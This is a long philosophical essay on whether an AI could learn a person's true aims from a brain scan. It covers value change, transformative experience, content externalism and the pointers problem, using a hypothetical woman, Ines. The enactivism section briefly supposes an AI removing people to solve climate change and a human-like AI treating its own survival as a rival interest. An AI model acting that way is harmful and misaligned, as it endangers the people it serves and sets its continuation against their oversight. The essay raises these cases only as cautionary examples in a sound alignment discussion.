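The essay about Flint's projects deals with how a person's intentions change, while the rainforest essay is mainly about larger questions: whether preferences are the right thing to consult at all, which beings matter morally, and whether the AI is one of them. Flint says there that people's current preferences are too mundane to be what he is looking for. His argument about boundaries is much stronger when it concerns a person's future aims.

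Ines's aims at 50 are facts about her, but some of their causes, such as the headteacher, were outside her when she was 20. A designer could enlarge the region to include the headteacher, then the village, then the whole country, and the forecast would presumably improve each time. But even a complete record of a closed system would leave out the AI's effect on what people there came to want if the designer made the record before introducing the AI.

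It is much less clear that the answer to what is beneficial is located anywhere. Given enough time, Ines could work out whether a certain large number is prime, even though the answer isn't stored in her head or anywhere else. If questions about what is good are like this, a designer needs a region that contains a capable reasoner, and a human brain meets that requirement far better than a rabbit does. On another view, what is good for the forest depends on what its creatures feel and need, and much of that information lies outside any one person. Or it may depend on what people would eventually come to care about, in which case the designer again has to predict their aims.

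Flint doesn't choose between these views. In one comment, he describes Yudkowsky as holding that we can't measure goodness in the material world independently of our minds or construct it entirely from our whims, and adds that he doesn't think Yudkowsky reached an answer. Not choosing is reasonable for someone who says he is deeply confused about what true benefit means, but it weakens the argument, because it is hard to be confident that a human brain lacks some information without knowing what kind of information it is.

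### Objections from readers

One reader doubted even the example of the toe, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could perhaps infer something about the values of humans, rabbits or rainforests from how a toe behaves, just as it might work out general relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. The reader worried that the toe would contain too much information, and that the AI would pick out values other than the ones its designer expected. Flint conceded that the information might be there, but warned that it would be nothing as concrete as values, because the designer doesn't yet know whether looking for values is the right approach to the problem.

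He could have given a firmer reply. Discussing whether language models could solve the problem of making AI safe, Flint points out that even a very intelligent person can't become an expert at a game if nobody tells them the rules or lets them play. Intelligence helps someone use evidence but can't replace it. If two different histories could have produced the same toe, nobody could tell from the toe which one happened. The apple is a special case because it obeys laws that hold everywhere. An AI might likewise learn from a toe some things that are true of nearly all humans, such as that they feel pain, but the headteacher's plans for her school leave no trace in Ines's toe.

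Another reader thought that Flint was drawing out the consequences of the fact that people are part of the world they act on. Researchers often picture an agent as separate from its environment, receiving observations and sending back actions. Flint considers his criticism of this picture central to his work, because the picture rests on the assumption that each agent has an unchanging algorithm at its core. If the agent's values belong to that algorithm, experience can teach the agent how to get what it wants but can never change what it wants. That is a fair description of a chess program. Anyone who describes Ines this way has already assumed that her deepest aims are fixed, so the success of such models elsewhere is no evidence that her aims are fixed.

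Flint and the reader also discussed schemes in which an AI works out what wise humans would conclude about the hard questions, or in which AI systems debate those questions. Flint doubted that designers could avoid the questions so easily. The reader replied that designers who use these schemes are committing, often without noticing, to the answer that humans should figure it out. The reader added that every solution will involve this commitment because humans are building the AI, and that they can only be more or less deliberate about it. The same applies to the AI Flint prefers. To help people develop their intentions, it needs a way to tell helping from manipulating. Its designers will have to supply one from their own present views or have the AI learn it from some part of the world. They must then explain why that source is good enough, just as the people who want to scan a brain must.

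Flint had suggested that an AI should help align both human intentions and its own with something "bigger" than either. A reader objected that changing intentions show only that an AI should expect them to change. Flint answered that by "bigger" he meant prior to those intentions, or the cause of them, so designers should build on whatever generates a person's intentions over time. But the cause of a person's aims is not necessarily a good guide to what those aims should be. Ines could be led to a school by a headteacher's encouragement or to gambling by a casino's advertising. An AI that served whatever generated her intentions would have no reason to prefer the headteacher's influence unless it also had a standard for telling good influences from bad ones.

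Flint mentions one possible standard elsewhere, though he doesn't propose it as the "something bigger". He says that Buddhists choose their values by the consequences of holding them, particularly whether those values lead towards the end of suffering, and that the Buddha recommended people check this for themselves. When a reader asked whether suffering was anything more than a bad score on a person's own utility function, Flint replied that it was a real thing, like bread or stones. This standard would favour the school over the casino, and people would have to learn from experience which values meet it. But Petersen's argument that final values can't be learned would apply to it too. If Ines revised all her other values according to whether they reduced suffering, reducing suffering would be her final value, and a good enough scan might have found it when she was 20.

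## How philosophers describe aims learned from experience

Petersen's argument that nobody can learn a final value assumes that people correct an aim only by comparing it with a further aim they already have. Several philosophers think that experience can correct an aim. They disagree about how, and about how much a person can know in advance about what they will come to want.

### Aims as hypotheses

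The American pragmatist John Dewey held that people act before they have aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives his example of a newborn infant, who at first cries from hunger without any purpose. The infant notices that crying brings a feed and relief, and begins to cry in order to get them. It now has what Dewey calls an end-in-view, a foreseen result that someone uses to direct their actions. The original impulse could have led elsewhere, just as a small child's urge to move about energetically can turn into quite different skills depending on what adults teach.

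In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey treats an end-in-view as provisional, much like a hypothesis. Someone who adopts an aim may find, while planning or pursuing it, that it requires more or appeals less than they had thought. Dewey retells Charles Lamb's story about people who first taste roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep building houses to burn down with pigs in them. The story is funny because nobody can sensibly decide how much they want roast pork while ignoring what they must do to get it. Ines, at 20, wants to be a judge but has never sat through a month of hearings. Once she knows what the career involves, she may reasonably want it less.

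When a person reaches an aim, the result has further effects that help or hinder what they do next. Dewey therefore denies any fixed division between what people want as a means and what they want for its own sake. Critics reply that he confuses an end with the plan for reaching it. Villagers who stop burning down houses to roast pigs still like pork, and they have only begun to take into account the loss of the houses, which they valued anyway. The critics seem right about the villagers. If Ines gives up the law because it would take her away from her friends, she may likewise have cared about her friends all along. Dewey makes a good case that people should revise their aims as they learn more, but they could be doing so by standards they already had.

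### Learning what matters

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) makes the bolder claim that people learn what matters from experience in much the same way as they learn facts. Someone who has seen many crows, all of them black, concludes that crows are black. Someone who spends a term teaching young children and finds most afternoons absorbing can conclude in the same way that teaching is worth doing. Either conclusion could be wrong. Her class, for example, may have been unusually easy. On this account, her enjoyment is evidence about the work and need not have been her aim.

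Millgram argues against instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning only works out how to achieve the ends a person already has. Someone who reasoned only in this way would be badly equipped for unfamiliar circumstances, because all their ends would come from earlier ones. Ines could not have worked out from her ambitions at 20 how much it matters that a shy boy in her class has started to read aloud. If Millgram is right, Petersen's regress of standards never begins, because people can correct their aims through experience without a prior standard, just as they can correct their beliefs about crows by looking at crows, without a prior belief about their colour.

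Ines probably had a higher-order desire all along, meaning a desire about her own desires, such as the wish to want what is really worth wanting. That wish would explain why she paid attention to what her afternoons taught her, but not what she learned from them. Most children similarly wish to believe what is true, but that doesn't mean they already know the boiling point of mercury. Calling Ines's wish her real final value would make her fixed core as vague as Scrooge's happiness.

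It is harder to say what the afternoons are evidence of. If they show that teaching is worthwhile whatever anyone thinks of it, some values must exist independently of people's opinions, which many philosophers doubt. If they show only that teaching suits her, what she discovers is partly a fact about her own temperament. That fact may already have been true of her at 20, though she would still have needed the classroom to find it out.

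### Choosing to become a parent

People deciding whether to have a child usually try to imagine life with one and life without, and then choose whichever seems better. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that this is not a rational way to decide, whichever option they choose. Her argument begins from the ordinary theory of rational choice, on which the expected value of an act $A$ is

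$$EV(A) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid A)\, v(o_i),$$

where the $o_i$ are its possible outcomes, $P(o_i \mid A)$ is the chance of each outcome if the person does $A$, and $v(o_i)$ is how good that outcome would be. A rational person chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose that Ines, who wanted no children at 20, reconsiders at 34. She assigns her current life a value of 0 and thinks life with a child has a 70% chance of going well. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one −20, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she should have one. If the good outcome is worth only 8, the expected value is −0.4, so she should not. Decision theory allows rough estimates, but Paul claims that Ines cannot make even a rough one, because she doesn't know what being a parent is like.

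Paul borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she could not have known whether it would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches something a person could not have learned without having it. She thinks having a first child is another example, because nothing earlier in a person's life is similar enough for them to know what it will be like.

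Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the odds. In an unfamiliar restaurant, a cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst version is least bad, and an adventurous diner can pick the dish whose best version is most delicious. Neither needs probabilities, but both need to know roughly how good or bad each dish could be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, or anything like it cannot say how bad the worst version would be. Paul accepts that Ines might guess the value of parenthood correctly, but says this would be luck. She also accepts that people can have children for other reasons, such as needing an heir, and her argument applies only to those who choose based on what they expect parenthood to be like.

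Parenthood can also be personally transformative, meaning it changes a person's core preferences. The invented scores below, out of 10, show why this causes a separate problem.

| Whose values do the judging | Life with a child | Life without |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at 34, before she decides | 4 | 6 |
| Ines later, if she has a child | 9 | 3 |
| Ines later, if she doesn't | 3 | 7 |

Here Ines knows every score, so ignorance is no longer the problem. By her present values she should not have a child. But she will later be glad of whichever choice she makes, so she can't decide by asking which one she would later approve of. Edna Ullmann-Margalit reports a similar case in *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He now approved of having preferences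 that he hadn't wanted to acquire before the birth. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly.

Crockett (2026) writes in *Transformative Experience* that a first taste of durian teaches people what the fruit is like and how they value it. But whether they like it may depend on a palate they have had for years, so the taste could reveal a preference without creating one. Of the two kinds of transformation, only personal transformation clearly gives people aims they did not have before.

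### Testimony and statistics

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates Ines's ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that people learn something about parenthood by helping to bring up a much younger sibling or by watching a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that new parents are usually short of sleep and money, and that plenty of childless people know what that is like. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, so a person with a good imagination could start by imagining the babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood.

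Paul replies to Harman that if looking after a sibling taught someone what parenthood is like, that person has already been transformed. This reply is consistent, but it makes her claim hard to test, since she can reclassify anyone who turns out to have known what to expect. Her claim that prospective parents cannot judge the value of parenthood with any accuracy also seems too strong. A woman who is wretched after one bad night knows something relevant about a year of bad nights, although she may not know how much she would come to mind them as a parent.

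A different reply is that Ines could know how good parenthood would be without knowing what it would be like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It would still be reasonable to look. Statistics about parents might play the same role for Ines as reports from people who have looked inside the box.

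When Paul wrote, the statistics were much less encouraging than the reports about the box. Parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives by many measures, people who had never had children were about as satisfied as those whose children had left home, and one study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul mainly objects to relying on such figures at all. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the average parent is less satisfied. If the average parent were more satisfied, Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, would by the same reasoning have to have a child. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because the women's own feelings play no part in them.

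But Sally can use both her feelings and the figures. Her lifelong wish for a child is evidence about what sort of parent she would be, and a study of people who shared that wish would help her more than the average for everyone. The difficulty is finding the right group. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't conclude that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half, and a prospective parent may belong to some exceptional group without knowing it. This is a good reason for caution, but the same problem arises whenever people apply statistics to themselves, including when they decide whether to have an operation.

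Richard Pettigrew applies the same approach to changing preferences. People can find out how parenthood tends to change what others want, and give weight to both their present and likely future values. In the table, a life with a child gets 4 from Ines now and 9 from the parent she would become, and a childless life gets 6 and 7. With equal weights, the two lives tie at 6.5. If her later values count for three quarters, having a child wins by 7.75 to 6.75. If her present values do, staying childless wins by 6.25 to 5.25. The result depends on the weights, which Ines still has to choose. Paul also objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests need balancing, and that it may be impossible to compare a 9 from one self with a 6 from another.

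These objections are mostly about whether the choice can be rational. They do little to show that parenthood leaves people's aims unchanged. Pettigrew's figures could help Ines only if other parents' preferences had changed in a regular way. Regular changes would, however, depend less on the accidents of one person's life than the influence of a particular headteacher does.

### Opting and drifting

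Ullmann-Margalit described the problem of changing standards three decades before Paul. In *Opting*, she suggests that rational choice theory resembles Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She uses "opting" for a big personal decision that will change a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone, and that the person recognises as such when making it. The rejected life also stays with them as a standard for judging how the chosen one has gone. Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry, may have opted in this sense.

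On her account, opting differs from ordinary changes of mind because a person cannot calculate the result in advance. Someone who learns an ordinary fact revises a few beliefs and can work out how the others should shift. Opting changes how a person forms such judgements, including what they notice and what they count as evidence. She compares it to suddenly seeing a different figure in an ambiguous picture. The person has to choose using their present way of judging, knowing that they will later assess what they do in a different way that they can't yet foresee.

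She suggests that people can sometimes avoid the problem by breaking the decision into small, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man could live with him first, and an academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country could teach there for a term. This is sensible advice, but the steps may change the person who takes them. After a year of living together, the woman will judge the marriage partly by standards she formed during that year.

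A person who drifts also takes small steps, but without realising that anything large is at stake. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can become locked into a career or a marriage without ever making a definite decision about it. Ines could easily have come to the school this way. She might cover a class for a term as a favour at 31, agree to another because the school has found nobody else, and notice at 36 that she no longer reads the law reports. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences are gradual and cumulative, so a person may change as deeply by drifting as by opting.

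Drifting gives Ines no reason to trust the values she ends up with. They may be good, but she didn't adopt them because they were good. Ullmann-Margalit thinks some drifters also deceive themselves, because they ignore signs from which any well-informed onlooker would see that the first step commits them to a course they can't reverse.

Some new aims come from making a choice, not from what happens afterward. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that transform the person as she makes them, and argues that the first kind may pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. In the second kind, a person whose existing reasons do not settle the matter commits to one option, and so gives herself a further reason to choose it. If Ines became a teacher in this way, she would have made the value partly her own by committing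 to it, rather than learning that it was there or drifting into it.

### Working towards a value

Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks that the usual examples mislead because they focus on a single moment of decision. People who become parents have often spent years imagining parenthood, reading about it and watching other people's children. Thomason explains in a review of the book that, for Callard, a couple's decision to have a child is part of a much longer change that began before it and continues after it.

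Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the work of coming to care about something one does not yet properly value. The Philosophical Quarterly's review of her book *Aspiration* describes Gina, a student considering a course in music appreciation. She doesn't care much for classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with caring so little. She may have to struggle to stay awake through symphonies while she tries to love them. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she fully understood it she would already value it.

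Callard calls Gina's reasons for taking the course "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate reasons she does not have yet. A music lover listens to a quartet for its own sake. Gina listens partly for that reason, but she knows she understands it poorly. She therefore corrects herself by a standard she has not yet reached, which is hearing what a good listener hears. Getting closer to it counts as improvement even if her tastes at the start gave her no way to specify it.

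Paul proposes that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Callard objects that this gives them no way to prefer one discovery to another. Curious people would have as much reason to join a cult as to study music, since either would reveal who they become. Gina's partial grasp of music gives her a reason to choose the music course in particular.

Ines could have become a teacher in any of these ways. She opted if she resigned from the law one morning, knowing that she was giving up one life for another and would come to see things differently. She drifted if she kept agreeing to one more term. She aspired if she noticed in the first term that the headteacher saw something in the work that she could not yet see, and stayed to learn to see it. The outward events might be almost the same in all three cases.

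Callard's account depends heavily on the idea of a partial grasp. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, separates the reasons a music student, Gina, might have for taking her class from Callard's explanation of why she takes it. Curiosity or the wish to have something to talk about with friends might be enough, and Gina already has both. The higher-order objection also returns here, since she evidently wants to become someone who loves music. But she could not tell from that desire which of two performances of the same quartet is better, and much of what she has to learn is of that sort.

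A further worry is that nobody can tell aspiration from self-deception while it is happening. Suppose another student, Paola, wants to seem cultivated and has persuaded herself that she is beginning to love Schubert. She attends the same lectures as Gina, works as hard to stay awake and reports the same progress. Each expects to understand her reasons better later. Waiting for the result may not settle the matter either. After spending four years and a good deal of money on Schubert, Paola could become sincerely devoted to him, just as cult members come to value their new life and describe the old one as blindness.

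Some evidence is available before the end. Gina admits that she understands little, listens when nobody is watching, and can be disappointed by a dull performance of a famous piece. Someone who is pretending to herself tends to claim that she hears more than she does and to admire whatever the people around her admire. This evidence isn't conclusive, but a scientist halfway through a research project often can't tell whether they are making progress or fooling themselves, and everyone still accepts that the two are different. The objection limits how confident an aspirant can be, and is a good reason for them to seek out people who will tell them when they are wrong.

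### When a change counts as learning

If experience can teach people what to want, some changes in their values are learning and others are not. The accounts of Millgram and Callard suggest distinguishing them by whether the change depended on what the newly valued thing is actually like. This is a better test than whether the person is glad afterwards, since the cult member is glad too. Ines would have lost interest in teaching if the children in her class had learned nothing from her or had been unhappy there, but if she becomes addicted to gambling at 40, she will keep betting no matter how strong the evidence against it is.

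It also matters whether she can explain to someone with her old values what they were missing. Ines at 50 could tell her younger self about the boy who began to read aloud, and the younger Ines, who cared about people treated unfairly, would understand at least part of why it mattered. A gambler can describe the thrill of the casino, but this gives a listener who doesn't feel it little reason to think they are missing something important.

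Many changes in a person's values mix conformity with learning. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they have joined. An emigrant who would have adopted any country's outlook just as readily has conformed without learning much. But the same person may also have found that a particular custom, such as a long midday meal with the neighbours, is better than what they were used to. Two people who both learn in this way might still learn different things because they had the same experiences in a different order.

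Parenthood is the hardest case. Paul says that hormonal changes in mothers and fathers may underlie their attachment to a newborn. Ines would presumably have come to love whichever child she had, so her love doesn't depend closely on what that child is like. In that respect her values simply changed. Yet any child matters a great deal, and living with one may have taught her this more thoroughly than anything else could have. Paul shows that parents gain knowledge and that their preferences often change, but it doesn't follow that the knowledge caused the change.

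The distinction also helps Ines at 20, who may want to grow wiser but can't picture most of the ways she will change. She has a reason to give weight to what she will want at 50 if she comes to want it by paying attention to children and finding out what helps them, but she has no such reason to defer to the woman in the casino.

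## Whether present intentions depend on things outside the head

Most people who argue about how Ines will change, including Flint, accept that a good enough scan could show what she intends on the day of the scan. Content externalists doubt this because they think two people with identical bodies and brains could intend different things if their surroundings differed. Internalists reply that a person's intentions depend only on properties of their own body, such as the state of the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* includes intentions among the attitudes in dispute. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, reports that philosophers have reached no consensus, though a bare majority in a 2009 survey described themselves as externalists.

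### Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument for externalism in 1975. Philosophers had traditionally assumed that a state of mind requires nothing to exist except the person who is in it. Putnam points out that jealousy, as people ordinarily understand it, violates this assumption, because a man can be jealous of his neighbour only if he has a neighbour. Keeping the assumption would require redescribing jealousy so that the man could be jealous of a figment of his imagination.

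Putnam then imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth and has a duplicate of every person on it. Its one difference is that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, consists of other elements. The year is 1750, when nobody on either planet knows any of the relevant chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls the other liquid "twater". When a woman on Earth says that water is wet, she is talking about water, while her duplicate is talking about twater. Burge and others extended the argument from words to thoughts. If the woman is thirsty, she wants water and her duplicate wants twater, although their brains are the same. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates, but other examples avoid this problem.)

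Suppose Ines plans to spend Saturday helping her daughter Marta, who is struggling with fractions. On Twin Earth, a duplicate of Ines plans to help the girl she calls Marta, whom Ines has never met. Each woman's plan succeeds only if her own Marta gets help. An AI that sent an excellent tutor to the girl on Twin Earth would do what the duplicate wanted but not what Ines wanted. Yet scans of the two women would match in every detail, so no one could tell from an unlabeled scan which child its owner meant to help.

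Ines's intention can still be in her head even if nobody could identify it from her head alone. Donald Davidson compared such cases to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still on the skin. A doctor with only a sample of the burnt skin might be unable to tell whether the sun or a lamp had burnt it. McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, likewise denies that externalists have to think of the mind as spread out through space.

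Twin Earth also does little to weaken the causal argument. The two women get up at the same time on Saturday and sharpen the same number of pencils, so whatever moves them to act seems to be the same in both. Some philosophers conclude that the difference in their surroundings should play no part in explaining behaviour. They may be right, and a psychologist who only wanted to predict what Ines would do on Saturday could ignore the difference. But an AI acting on her behalf has to take it into account, because it affects what would count as success.

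### Words that other people define

In 1979 Tyler Burge published an example that, unlike Putnam's, depends on how other people use a word rather than on chemistry. Larry has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He also believes that he has it in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge thinks this false belief is still about arthritis, because Larry's community uses the word for a disease of the joints and Larry would accept a doctor's correction. If Larry had the same body and past experiences but lived among people who also used "arthritis" for various other rheumatic ailments, his belief would be true, and it would be about a different, broader condition.

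Ines's ambition at 20 could depend on other people in the same way. Suppose she thinks that judges question suspects and direct the search for evidence. Some judges in France do this, but none in her country. By Burge's reasoning, she intends to become a judge and is wrong about what judges do. A duplicate who grew up where the word "judge" covers such investigators intends to become something else and is right about what that work involves.

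Tim Crane rejects this conclusion. He argues that someone in Larry's position is disposed to say and do the same things in both communities, and so has the same, broader concept in both. If Crane is right, Ines never intended to be a judge as her neighbours understand the word. An AI that accepted Burge's account might help her into law school, while one that accepted Crane's might steer her towards the police. Either AI would do better to tell her what judges in her country do and see how she responds. Burge seems right that she would accept the correction about the word, but she could accept it without wanting the job.

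### What the duplicates share

Many philosophers accept these examples but think that duplicates still share something important. They call this narrow content, as opposed to the wide content that varies with the surroundings. An early suggestion was that the thirsty women on the two planets both want the clear, drinkable liquid in front of them. But Burge claims that his kind of argument applies to concepts like "clear" as well, and it is hard to find a description in which no concept depends on the surroundings.

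Jerry Fodor proposed instead that narrow content is a function, a rule that takes the thinker's context and returns a wide content. If $N$ is what Ines and her duplicate share, then

$$N(\text{Earth}) = \text{help Marta}, \qquad N(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{help the other girl}.$$

Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block object that a rule like this isn't content, because a belief has to be true or false, and $N$ is neither until someone supplies a context. This is a fair objection to calling $N$ "content", but it matters little to someone with a scan. If the scan contains $N$, anyone who also knows where Ines lives can work out that she means Marta, and a label with her name and address might be enough to tell them that.

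Knowing Ines's surroundings on the day of the scan will not always be enough to identify what she intends. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, point out that in most of Putnam's and Burge's cases the thinker's history fixes what the thought is about. Someone who moved from Earth to Twin Earth this morning would still be thinking about water, even though Twin Earth has none. Suppose a man pulled Ines out of the sea when she was 12, and she intends to thank him one day. He has an identical twin, both brothers were on the beach, and neither remembers the rescue. Her brain and a map of everything around her today may not show which brother she intends to thank.

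Such cases are rare. Ines lives in the same house as Marta, and most of the people and places in her plans fit her memories of them better than anything else nearby does. Someone with a scan and a good map could therefore identify most of what she is thinking about.

Even when the map shows which object she has in mind, it may not show what she takes it to be. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball as it flies past. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or for food, or it may only have been responding to something small, dark and moving, in which case it made no mistake. A perfect map of an ordinary pond wouldn't show which is right, because the flies there are also food and small, dark and moving. Petersen sympathises with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who doubts that there is a definite answer for the frog. If the frog had more ways of perceiving and responding,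 that would rule out some of these interpretations. For example, if it could also smell its prey, and left for another pond after catching too much metal, it would more plausibly be hunting flies.

Ines has far more links to Marta than the frog has to flies. If another girl took Marta's place, Ines would notice and go looking for her daughter. But her wish for Marta to "do well" at school may be as indefinite as the frog's state. If high marks and enjoyment have always gone together for Marta, Ines may never have had to consider which she wants. In that case, neither a scan nor a map could supply the answer.

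A designer who accepts externalism can examine a larger region, including Marta, the people who share Ines's language and enough of the past to determine who is who. Flint's boundary argument also supports examining a larger region, but to capture events that will change Ines's aims, whereas externalists need to capture what her present aims are about. Alternatively, the designer can scan only Ines and have the AI interpret the scan using what it knows about the world. An AI that works in her village can often do this just by looking around. Interpreting an old scan is harder. If the court where Ines hoped to sit has closed, and another with the same name has opened elsewhere, the AI will need to know the history of both.

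### Otto's notebook

Putnam and Burge argue that the mind's contents depend on the world, without claiming that the mind itself extends outside the body. Clark and Chalmers defend a separate view, called the extended mind, that parts of some people's minds are literally outside their bodies.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is good, hears about it too, recalls the address, and walks there. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because his notes do for him what memory does for her.

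They also imagine a Twin Otto who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. Unlike Putnam's duplicates, who behave alike, Otto and his twin go to different places, so this external difference plays a part in what they do.

Clark and Chalmers use a belief as their example, but an intention could be external in the same way. Suppose Ines keeps a list of the pupils she has promised to see each week and remembers only that she will see whoever is on it. A scan of her brain would reveal a plan to follow the list but not the pupils' names.

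Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, among others, charge defenders of the extended mind with confusing what a mind depends on with what is part of it. A diver can't breathe underwater without her air tank, but the tank isn't part of her body. Defenders reply that they understand this difference and count Otto's note as a belief because it does the job of a belief. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether doing that job is enough to make something a belief. Adams and Aizawa think it isn't, because marks on paper mean something only when somebody interprets them, whereas a real belief has meaning without an interpreter.

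Critics also ask why, if the notebook counts, Otto doesn't believe everything in an encyclopaedia he could easily consult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark and Chalmers answered that Otto must have consciously endorsed the information and written it down himself. These conditions exclude the encyclopaedia but fit badly with the rest of the theory, because if anything that does the job of a belief is a belief, it shouldn't matter who wrote it down. The critics may well be right about where Otto's mind ends, but a designer who wants to know which pupils Ines plans to see still needs her list.

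A commenter on Flint's rainforest essay similarly found it hard to say where "I" am, because anyone who entered their bedroom would see their thoughts all over the walls and whiteboards, and could learn more from those than from the commenter in a coma. Flint agreed. He had once stayed in an absent man's room for a few weeks, and felt that he was learning from him through the man's systems and the way he organised his things.

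Both rooms contained evidence about their owners, but evidence about a mind need not be part of it. The comparison with a coma concerns what a visitor can learn, and a complete scan of the unconscious reader's brain might contain far more information than the whiteboards. The whiteboards would matter most if they held plans that the reader had forgotten and would resume on seeing them, because the room would then serve the same function as Otto's notebook.

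### What matters to a living thing

Enactivists in cognitive science think of a mind as something a living creature does in its dealings with its surroundings. *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Cannon) starts from the single cell. A cell continually produces the components that produce it, and to survive it must let some substances in and expel others. Things around the cell therefore matter to it in different ways, long before anything like thought exists. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism discerns what matters to it. On their account, importance depends on both the organism and the world, so the organism neither detects importance that is already there nor simply invents it. For example, sugar is food only because some creatures can live on it.

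This is a reason to doubt that Ines's brain contains anything like a list of values, but a weaker reason to distrust the scan. A complete record of a cell would include its metabolism, and a good enough biologist could use that to work out which substances the cell needs, including some it has never been exposed to. Cannon himself argues that what is relevant to a being depends on what kind of being it is, and a scan of Ines would presumably show a good deal about that.

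Cannon applies the enactive view to AI. He thinks most researchers try to make AI safe by defining its objective correctly. He includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal, in which the machine starts out uncertain what its objective is. A machine told to solve climate change might still do it by getting rid of people. Cannon would instead make the AI as similar to humans as possible, with a body, a place in a physical and social world, tools, and a precarious life of its own to maintain. He reasons that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on its nature, so beings with similar natures will have similar values.

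He admits that similarity guarantees nothing, because humans are very like one another and have still built nuclear weapons. In the example of the two mothers, Ines and her duplicate are as similar as two people could be, but if both girls needed a medicine and there was only one dose, their mothers would be rivals. An AI that cared about survival exactly as people do would care about its own survival, which could make it a rival too. Similarity might still help it see why removing everyone is no solution to climate change. But Cannon suspects that the AI would become less useful as it became more human, because it would lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

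Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that stored information can account for what a creature knows but not for its desires, intentions and values, which depend on how a living body's own fluctuations drive it to act. A digital computer works only by keeping such fluctuations from affecting the result. If Kiefer is right, a digital simulation based on Ines's scan would not want anything. It might still help a designer find out what Ines wants, just as a simulated storm can help forecast rain without producing any. Kiefer's argument would undermine this use only if leaving out the fluctuations made the simulation answer differently from Ines.

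### The pointers problem

Even with a complete scan and a good map, an AI has to match the things Ines thinks about with things in the world, and some of her ideas may not match anything. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth traces this difficulty to what people's values are about. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of other people, but they don't observe these things directly. They infer them from light and sound. Statisticians call a quantity that someone infers but doesn't observe a latent variable. Wentworth models a person as an agent who chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

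$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid a\right],$$

where $X$ stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, $u(X)$ is how much the person values them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average according to that model. The person can act only on this estimate but wants the real thing. Ines wants Marta to be happy, not just to look happy to her mother. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, corresponds to $X$.

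Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when its news shows mass graves, but they miss a genocide in another world because nothing in its pictures draws attention to it. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its possible actions instead, but they would then have to predict the results, and some actions would involve concepts they don't have. A medieval farmer, for example, could not have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

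Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. Externalists have a similar difficulty. Paul Boghossian describes a planet called Dry Earth, whose inhabitants are duplicates of us but have the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes. He argues that externalists must say implausible things about what these people are thinking, since there is no liquid for their thoughts to be about.

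So if Wentworth's AI uses the person's model of the world, it will share the person's mistakes and predict badly. If it uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not appear in it. He is more hopeful about ordinary objects. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien could discover that examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Marta should be an easy case too. "Unfair treatment", which Ines wants to prevent, is much harder, because people who agree on every fact about a case can still disagree about whether it was unfair.

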